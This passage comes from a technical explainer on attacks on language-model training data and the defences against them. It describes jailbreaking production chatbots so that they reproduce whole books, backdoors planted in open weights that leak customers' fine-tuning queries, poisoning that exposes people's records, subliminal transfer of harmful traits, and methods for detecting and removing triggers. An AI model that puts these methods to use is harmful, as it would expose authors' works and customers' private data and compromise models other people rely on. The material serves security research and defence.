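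In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages of prose. They report that when the models were given summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, they reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of some of those books. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

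That headline figure counts any run of five or more matching words. The team split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, generated 100 passages from the summary of each one, and compared every passage with the whole book. Any word of the book that fell inside a matching run in any of the passages counted as recovered. This is how the matches broke down by length for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors:

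| Length of the matching run | Share of the recovered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

Cooper argues that five words is far too short. The usual minimum of 50 tokens is about 37 words, and an ordinary five-word phrase can match by chance, especially when the models write 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries may also reveal too much, since they are about half as long as the excerpts and keep the events in the same order. If a summary mentions a man locking a door, a model could easily write "locked the door behind him" without having memorized the book. The team removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, but this doesn't remove the hint.

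On average, the metric counted 48.5% of a book as recovered. Runs of at least 20 words made up 11.7% of that, or roughly 5.7% of a book. Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated books and with text generated from them, and say that chance matches were well below their results. Cooper objects that they didn't run the controls needed to show how many of the matches were false. A good control would be to put a book written after the models' training through the whole procedure, including the summaries.

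The long matches are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as real extraction. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, and the longest runs in the study exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, it never produced a run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 test books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories instead of novels also produced almost no long runs, though the team tested this on only one book. So fine-tuning can make a model reproduce large parts of some books, but the 85–90% figure shouldn't be used as a measure of how much.

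### Copying books from four commercial chatbots

An attacker may not need to change the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prompts alone can get four production models to reproduce whole books. Cooper and colleagues had already generated the first Harry Potter book from an open-weight model, where they could control how it chose each token. For the production models, they had to work through the companies' APIs, with the safeguards in place.

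The attack had two stages. In the first, the team gave the model part of a book's opening, usually its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. They scored the reply against the rest of the opening:

score = longest run of matching words ÷ number of words in the rest of the opening

The team went on to the second stage only if the score was at least 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used the Best-of-N jailbreak on them, with up to 10,000 attempts.

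In the second stage, they repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more text from the book, so everything after the opening came from the model. The loop ended when the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or when the number of requests reached a limit. Sometimes an API error ended it early.

The team then had to measure how much of the book they had. An exact comparison would have been too strict, so they used a measure called near-verbatim recall, which a program calculates in steps. It finds runs of words that are identical and in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to 10 words, and discards anything shorter than 100. The result is:

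near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks ÷ all words in the book

Suppose a model copies 60 words correctly, gets three wrong and copies another 55. The program joins the two runs and counts 115 words. If the second run had only 30 words, the total would be 90 and the program would count none of them. The measure also misses text that the model writes in the wrong order, so it tends to undercount.

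These are the results for the first Harry Potter book, which has about 80,000 words. The cost covers only the second stage.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

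Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. But most runs recovered 10% or less, even though the team had mostly chosen books that an open-weight model was known to have memorized heavily. All four models failed the first stage on *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words.

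The figures can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards, because the team adjusted the settings for each model to extract as much text as possible and reported the best single run with those settings. For Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed the result. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but sometimes continued when the team repeated the same request later. The team recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals. GPT-4.1 had therefore memorized more than the table shows, though this version of the attack required the team to supply the first sentence of every chapter.

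Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early runs until the team changed their settings and prompts. Claude refused some requests for long continuations but not for shorter ones. A filter that judges each reply separately may have trouble with this attack, because no single reply contains much of the book.

### How the companies responded

The team ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and reported the attack to all four companies on 9 September. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu, though the paper doesn't connect this with the attack. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

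All of these models are several generations old, and the results don't show how well their successors would resist. Liu and colleagues also extracted long passages from one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from two other models, but they fine-tuned the models first, so they didn't repeat the same experiment.

How much effort an attack takes may matter in court. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that both song lyrics recited by a model and the memorized copies inside it could infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026. That case involved simple prompts, whereas two of the four models Ahmed and colleagues tested needed a jailbreak. A company could argue that it isn't responsible for what a determined attacker extracts. Ahmed and colleagues also note that there are easier ways to pirate a book than extracting it from a chatbot, which can cost over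 $100.

### Extraction as proof of training

These experiments also provide a way to show that a company trained a model on a text, which membership inference can rarely do for a single document. Showing that the model recited a passage from memory is enough, because a model can memorize only text that was in its training data.

The difficult part is ruling out coincidence. Suppose that a model which had never seen a novel could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row would be:

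0.5^100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31

Allowing small errors and repeated attempts raises those odds, but far too little to matter. The usual exceptions are predictable texts, such as lists and licences, and passages that appeared in the prompt. Neither exception applies to most of a novel that a model writes out when given its opening sentence.

As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried the attack on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. Every model failed the first stage, as expected. But they tested only one such book, and because the attack stopped there, they never ran the continuation loop on a text the models couldn't have seen.

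Failing to extract a book also doesn't show that a company left it out of its training data. *The Duchess War* was in Books3, the same pirated collection as the others, yet no model could continue its opening.

As with membership inference, a positive result doesn't show where the company got the text. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two large datasets drawn from Common Crawl. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither dataset, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. This suggests that the companies trained on complete copies of the books, but it doesn't identify which copies. A web page missing from both datasets could also still have been in a company's own crawl.

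### Poison that exposes other people's data

A backdoor that switches off refusals could replace the jailbreak in these attacks, but only if the model had already memorized the text. Other kinds of poisoning make the model reveal more about particular people's data.

*Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, first showed how this could work. They assumed that an attacker contributes some of the training data but can't see the rest. This could happen if several hospitals trained a model together and used encryption to hide their records from each other.

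In the membership inference version, the attacker already has a copy of the target's record and wants to know whether someone else contributed it to the training data. The team tested this with image classifiers. The attacker adds several copies of the target picture with the wrong label, such as a dog labelled as a cat. If nobody else contributed the picture, the model learns to label it a cat and has a very high loss on the correct label. If somebody did, the correctly labelled example lowers that loss. Without poison, one picture among thousands might hardly affect the loss. The wrong labels make the model unsure about this picture, so a single correct example makes a much bigger difference.

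Poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data raised the share of training-set members that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An honest participant could be exposed just by contributing their data and letting the attacker query the finished model.

The team also hid a random six-digit number in the training text of a language model. For an attacker who knew the words around the number, adding poisoned text cut the typical number of guesses needed to find it from about 9,000 to 230. These were small models by today's standards. Because the attacker knew exactly which record or sentence to target, the attack is more plausible against a chosen person than as a way of collecting strangers' secrets.

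An attacker can relax that last requirement by teaching a model to memorize a certain kind of information. Suppose they expect a company to fine-tune a chatbot on short biographies of its customers. They write made-up biographies of famous people in roughly the same form and plant them in the pretraining data. The model learns to memorize details from texts like these. When the company later fine-tunes it on real customers, it may memorize a customer's details after seeing them only once, and the attacker can then prompt for them. Experiments show that this can work even when the attacker has only a vague idea of what the private data will look like. But the attacker has to get the poison into the right model and hope that somebody later fine-tunes it on suitable data.

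### Weights that store a customer's data

This kind of attack is easier for someone who publishes the model. Many companies download open weights and fine-tune them on private data, and they may have no practical way to check what the publisher did beforehand. Li and colleagues include such privacy attacks among the ways a supplier can compromise a model before fine-tuning.

*Privacy Backdoors*, a 2024 paper by Feng and Tramèr, shows how a publisher can turn parts of a network into traps for training examples. Take a simple neuron with input x:

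output = max(0, w · x + b)

Here w is the neuron's set of weights and b is a single number called the bias. When an example activates the neuron, one ordinary step of training changes them by:

change in w = −η × g × x

change in b = −η × g

where η sets the size of the step and g measures how much the neuron's output contributed to the loss. Dividing one change by the other cancels η and g:

change in w ÷ change in b = x

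If the weights changed by −0.06 and −0.10 and the bias by −0.02, the input must have been (3, 5), so the update stores a copy of the example in the weights. The attacker also makes the same update push the neuron's output so low that no later input activates it, because later examples would otherwise overwrite the copy.

The victim only has to fine-tune the model as usual. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker then compares the fine-tuned weights with the originals and does the division. This requires a copy of the fine-tuned weights, which the attacker could get if a company shares its model publicly. In the ideal case, the attacker recovers the training example exactly, even if it appears only once and the model is small.

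Real training makes the attack harder. If two examples in the same batch activate a neuron, the neuron stores a mixture of them. Many developers also use a training method called Adam, which rescales the change to each weight separately, so the simple division gives the wrong answer. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated the attack on image models and on BERT, a 2018 text model much smaller than a modern chatbot.

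In a newer attack, the publisher of an open-weight chat model trains it before release to respond to a secret instruction by reproducing queries from its training data word for word. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own examples, each made up of a customer's query and a good answer, and puts the resulting chatbot online. The publisher needs only the same access as any other user to enter the instruction and get the customers' queries back. The publisher can also specify the first few words of a query to search for a particular kind.

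The secret instruction is a backdoor trigger, but the text it extracts didn't exist when the publisher planted the backdoor. The model learned to recite training queries in general, and the company's fine-tuning supplied new ones. The company could search the publisher's documentation and test the downloaded model thoroughly without finding anything private, because the model wouldn't contain any private data yet.

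The attack relies on a common fine-tuning setting that calculates the loss on customers' queries as well as on the answers. A developer only needs the loss on the answers to teach a chatbot to reply, but several open-source training programs include the queries by default, so the model also learns to predict what customers wrote. A company that leaves this setting on is training the model to memorize its customers' messages, whether or not the publisher has planted a way to retrieve them.

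## Defences against poisoning and leakage

A company can largely prevent the theft of its customers' queries by changing one fine-tuning setting, but most attacks on training data have no such simple fix. A developer can check the data before training, test the finished model for backdoors, and limit how much any one document affects the weights, but attackers can get around each of these defences.

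### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record shows where a document came from, when the developer collected it and who has altered it since. It can't show whether the document is poisoned, but a developer who finds one poisoned page can use the records to trace others from the same website, contractor or account, and to identify the models trained on them. The developer can also cap how much text it takes from any one source. A cap would hinder an attacker who owns a few large websites, but it would do little against the comment spam that Graf and colleagues simulated, because the spammer posts on thousands of other people's sites.

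Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack. It also exposes an altered copy of an open-weight model on a lookalike website, as long as the downloader gets the hash from a trustworthy source. But it doesn't detect an attacker's edit in a Wikipedia snapshot, because the snapshot's hash is computed with the edit already included.

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all the public datasets and pretrained models it relies on.

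### Filtering and deduplication

In the comment simulation, quality filters discarded poisoned pages at about the same rate as ordinary ones, so a developer can't rely on these filters to catch well-written poisoned text.

Filters can also delete private information, such as telephone numbers and names. This works best when the information has a regular format. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which attackers reconstructed deleted details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

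Deduplication protects better against leakage than against poisoning. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing nine of the ten copies should therefore reduce the risk by much more than a factor of ten. But a model can still memorize a text it has seen once, especially in fine-tuning, and software that looks only for exact copies can miss near copies.

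A developer can also use a method called goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model never trains on the complete passage. Suppose the method leaves out 12 of the 50 tokens in a suffix, and the model can guess each of them correctly half the time. Even if the model has memorized the other 38, its chance of producing the exact suffix is 0.5^12, or about 0.02%. It could still produce a version with several words changed, which may reveal just as much. Segal and colleagues point out that neither this method nor deduplication gives any formal guarantee.

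### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Some data can change a model's behaviour even though no single example contains anything a filter could catch. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

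The team also did this with a version of GPT-4.1 that had started giving harmful answers on other subjects after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a copy trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions.

The effect depends on the two models starting with the same or very similar weights. The numbers a model writes depend slightly on all of its weights, including those that encode its preference for owls. Training another copy to write the same numbers moves its weights towards the first model's, so it acquires the preference too. Cloud and colleagues prove this for a single, small enough training step. The trait usually didn't pass between models from unrelated families.

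This limits the risk in a case like Olmo 3, where a different company's model wrote many of the answers. The risk is greater when developers use one version of their own model to write training data for another. An attacker could also take a popular open-weight model, train a harmful trait into a copy, and publish a dataset that the copy had written. The original model might then pick up the trait if someone fine-tuned it on this dataset. Filtering can't catch this because the examples contain no visible sign of the trait, so the best defence is a reliable record of which model wrote them.

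### Looking for a trigger in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it can test only the model itself. Ordinary security software is of limited use against backdoors. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that scanning software can look for malware in a model's files, but a backdoor in the weights involves no malicious code.

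TrojAI, the American intelligence agencies' research programme on backdoors, began in 2019 and tested two main ways of finding them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it worked best on small models when the tester had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's contests.

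Their final report is pessimistic about large language models. It describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is:

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody had planted. If most of the cows in an image model's training data are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that mistake like a planted trigger. So when a detector finds a string with an odd effect, that effect may be an accident of training rather than evidence of poisoning.

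### A competition to find five triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors that switch off refusals. The organizers used Rando and Tramèr's method to poison five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different trigger. They made the backdoors strong by poisoning 25% of the comparisons, far more than a real attacker is likely to manage.

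Contestants had the weights of all five models, a set of harmful requests, and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. They had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. The organizers added up the average safety scores for the five models, so a lower total meant a more successful attack:

| Strings added to the requests | Total safety score |
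|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Best team's strings | −33.4 |
| Second team's strings | −29.7 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Among the 12 valid entries, the second-placed team found one trigger exactly and all but the final character of another trigger. The team had also used the organizers' hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best teams compared the five models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should differ most from the same tokens' embeddings in the other models. For four of the models, the winning team used these differences to cut the list of likely tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens give only about 900 million five-token strings to search, compared with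 3.4 × 10^22 for the full list.

A real defender rarely has four related models with different backdoors, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The contest also couldn't measure false alarms, because all five models had backdoors and the contestants knew it. It rewarded harmful answers regardless of what caused them. On one model, the winning team's string worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it, so the team may have found a jailbreak instead of the backdoor.

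### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores whether a defender finds the actual trigger. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

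Three methods used the model's weights to search for a string that causes the behaviour, but none recovered a trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, because many strings can make a model stop refusing and the search stops at the first one it finds.

A simpler test did better. The team added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each one on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. Because the team had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger worked, the test shows that a defender could often recognize a trigger that was already among the candidates. Hughes and colleagues make a broader claim, that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works well. Testing each token in a vocabulary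 on its own is feasible, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

False alarms were a serious problem on some models. On one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests, so a high success rate was weak evidence that a token was the trigger. On a version of Qwen3-4B, 344 other tokens ranked above the trigger. The team reasonably sees a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself, but careless fine-tuning can cause the same weakness.

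To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly small changes to the input affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse:

suppression ratio = strength of this effect with the candidate token ÷ strength without it

A trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most misleading tokens and almost none of the triggers. This is promising, but the paper's method description gives a threshold of 0.70, so other researchers should fix a threshold in advance and test it on new models.

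Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify precisely. A Llama model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. In another attack, the model wrote negatively about a particular person whenever he was mentioned, with no added trigger. A search through random tokens wouldn't find this attack unless the defender already suspected who the target was.

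### Using extraction to find poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. The Microsoft team noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. With no message to answer, the model often writes out something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.

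Then it looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output. A trigger should be among them because it appears in every poisoned example.

Next, the scanner puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. If the fragment is a trigger, the model should give it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, predict its next tokens with more certainty, and produce a very different answer from usual. The scanner keeps the 10 highest-scoring fragments.

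Finally, it checks whether any of the 10 fragments changes the model's behaviour. In the main test, a fragment counted if it made the model's answers to different questions much more alike. In a second test, it had to at least double the rate of security flaws in the code the model wrote.

The team tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves by fine-tuning:

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
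|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| | Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from a public website | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 41 of the 47 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone checking a website with thousands of models would need a much better estimate of the false alarm rate, because even a 1% rate could produce more false reports than real ones.

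The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognize that an attacker could evade the scanner by training the model to respond only to the full trigger.

The team says its method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final step used a different measure for each of the two behaviours, and both were suited to the backdoors the team had planted. A backdoor that made a chatbot recommend a certain bank might not make its answers similar to one another or affect its code, so a scanner would need another measure to detect it.

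The method also depends on whether the model memorized the poison. That is likely when fine-tuning repeats a small dataset, but less certain for a few hundred documents in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens. The team tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. With *Winter Soldier* poison, the model could reproduce every poisoned document without revealing the trigger, because the trigger isn't in them.

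Another approach is to search for prompts similar in meaning to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose jailbreak backdoor is triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method flagged prompts that ask the model to play an old-fashioned character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, but they would point an investigator towards the trigger.

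### Catching the backdoor in use, and removing it

If a developer has found a trigger, they can train a monitor to detect when it is affecting the model. Reese and colleagues tested simple monitors called linear probes on 40 language models. For each model, they averaged the internal numbers for inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracted the average for other inputs. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a new input by how far its internal numbers lie in that direction.

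The probes had an average AUC of 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, when the testers used the best-scoring layer of the network for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Picking the layer after seeing the scores slightly inflates these results. More importantly, the probes learned from examples containing the trigger, so they can't find a trigger that the testers don't already know.

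Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder to split their internal activity into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't always control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it.

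Cutting out parts of the network is a cruder option. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, removing half of the attention heads, the parts that let a model combine information from different tokens, reduced the average success rate of refusal backdoors from 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general-knowledge exam. A backdoor that made models write negatively was harder to remove. Removing 90% of the network raised that backdoor's success rate from 46% to at least 61% and reduced the exam score to the level of guessing.

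### Differential privacy

The methods above look for particular kinds of poison or private text. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every training record, whatever it contains. Training is differentially private if, for any record and any possible set of outcomes:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

The same limit must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1. At ε = 2, the maximum is 7.4, and at ε = 10, it is about 22,000. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

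This gives a direct limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, no attack can identify more than about 7.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This limit applies to even the most unusual record and to attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best attack on OLMo identified only 3.8% at the same false-positive rate without this protection, but that figure is an average for one attack. At ε = 10, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain attacks at this false-positive rate.

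The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights (its gradient) and averages these changes. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length C, which is called clipping:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

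If C is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. The program then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise:

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ number of examples in the batch

The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ. Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The developer then calculates ε from σ, the number of updates and the chance that each example is in a batch.

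### What privacy costs

The noise is a bigger problem for models with more weights, because every weight receives some. Its total length is roughly σ × C × √(number of weights), or about 31,600 for a billion weights with σ and C both set to 1. With the same C, the summed gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples have a length of at most 1,000. A batch of 500,000 could reach 500,000 if every gradient pointed the same way, but real gradients point in different directions and the total is much smaller. Noise partly cancels out over many updates, but private training still needs very large batches, and therefore a lot more computation, to learn as much as ordinary training.

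Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much performance a model can lose when trained with DP-SGD. It has 1 billion weights and was trained from scratch with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Google prompted it with 50-token prefixes from its training data and detected no memorization. But it performed about as well as GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019. Google concluded that privately trained models could match non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

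VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a telephone number appears in hundreds of sequences, the model can still learn it.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that other steps in preparing the data, such as deduplication, can also break the guarantee. If adding one person's record makes the software delete several similar ones, the training data has changed by more than one record, which the calculation of ε didn't allow for.

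### Does differential privacy stop poisoning?

A limit on each record's influence also limits an attacker who supplies some of the records. With δ = 0, adding one poisoned record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Adding a second multiplies it by at most e^ε again, so for k records:

P(outcome with k poisoned records) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them)

Suppose clean training would produce a certain backdoor by accident once in a million runs. With 250 poisoned records and ε = 0.01, the limit is e^2.5 (about 12) times that probability, so the attack would succeed in at most about 12 runs in a million. With ε = 1, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits, which puts the limit far above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

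VaultGemma's ε is 200 times too large for the useful version of this guarantee. Its guarantee also applies to individual sequences rather than whole documents, and the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues contained enough text to fill at least 410 sequences. At ε = 2, even 10 poisoned sequences could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 485 million. In practice δ is above zero, so the allowance for failure also grows with each poisoned record.

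A privately trained model could still resist poisoning better than the formula guarantees, because the formula describes the worst possible case. Clipping would weaken an attack that relied on a few documents with unusually large gradients. But a backdoor planted by hundreds of similar documents is a repeated pattern, and a model that couldn't learn repeated patterns would learn nothing. Private training therefore has to allow them, and the calculation treats 250 poisoned documents the same as 250 honest ones about a rare disease.

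### Protecting fine-tuned models by combining two of them

Memorization is worst during fine-tuning, when a company can also afford to train more than one model. Segal and colleagues divide the fine-tuning data in half and train one model on each half. If a customer's record is in only one half, only one model can have memorized it. The system then combines the two models' predictions so that it is likely to output a token only if both models give that token a reasonable probability.

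To do this, it divides each token's probability by the typical probability, which is the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary, and takes the smaller result from the two models. Suppose there are only 10 possible tokens, and model A has memorized the next digit of a customer's account number:

| | Model A | Model B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the memorized digit | 91% | 10% | 15% |
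| Probability of each other digit | 1% | 10% | 9% |

Model A's typical probability is about 1.6%, so its relative values are 58 for the memorized digit and 0.64 for each of the others. Model B's relative values are all 1. Taking the smaller value for each digit gives 1 for the memorized digit and 0.64 for each of the others, which become 15% and about 9% when scaled to add up to 100%. Taking the smaller of the ordinary probabilities would have left the memorized digit at 53%.

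Before combining the models, the system also keeps only the 10 tokens that contribute most to the difference between each fine-tuned model and the original. It resets the other tokens to their relative values in the original model, which removes many faint traces of the training data.

The team tested the method on models with 7 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned for 50 passes to encourage memorization. The last column shows how often the attack succeeded on text outside the training data.

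| What the attacker guessed | One model, unprotected | Combined models | Text not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full 10-digit ID number | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Next token of a maths abstract | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token of a story | 92% | 60% | 45% |
| Next token of a program | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The combined models predicted new text at least as well as the unprotected one. However, the unprotected model had trained on only half of the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much predictive accuracy a company would lose by not training a single model on all of it.

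The method's proof limits the likelihood ratio, which compares the correct token's probability under this system with its probability under a similar one that didn't train on the record. For rare tokens, the limit is about 1.05 times a correction factor. The team expects this factor to be small for most prompts but hasn't proved it. The guarantee also assumes that no sensitive record, or close paraphrase of it, appears in both halves, so a company would have to group each customer's messages before dividing the data. It would also have to run three models for every answer. The team presents this as a defence for fine-tuning and hasn't tested it on pretraining.

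### Output filters

A provider can leave memorized text in the model and try to filter it out of answers. The filter compares each answer with the training data, or with a list of protected works, and blocks long matches. This works well against accidental copying, and it also protects text the provider can't remove from the weights without retraining.

Output filters that block only exact copies of training text are easy to get around. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy above a set length. The model still produced memorized passages with small changes, sometimes without any special prompting. Asking for a different style, such as all capital letters, made such output easier to get. A filter that blocks near copies would catch more memorized passages but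 interrupt more legitimate quotations and common phrases.

A filter can reveal the training data it is meant to protect. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a passage and see whether the filter blocks it. If it does, the passage was probably in the training data. This membership test is far more reliable than measuring the loss. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of leak to recover private cryptographic keys from a training set, even when the model hadn't memorized them. A provider can reduce the risk by filtering only against works that are already public.

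### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular documents without retraining the whole model. A common method continues training with the aim reversed for the unwanted text:

minimize: loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

The first part preserves the model's abilities and the second makes the unwanted text less probable. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too high, the model performs worse in general, and if it is too low, the model may still produce the unwanted text.

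Unlearning can make a model stop producing the targeted text without removing it from the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget. The models then recovered other forgotten facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data, reaching 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. Storing the weights less precisely, which companies often do to save memory, can also undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% after each weight was compressed to 4 bits.

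In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. None of the methods reliably removed the effects of the poison, even with a generous amount of computation. The dependable remedy is to return to a copy of the weights from before the model was trained on the poisoned documents, and train again without them. The developer must have saved such a copy and know when the poison entered the training run.

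## One red-team programme for all three attacks

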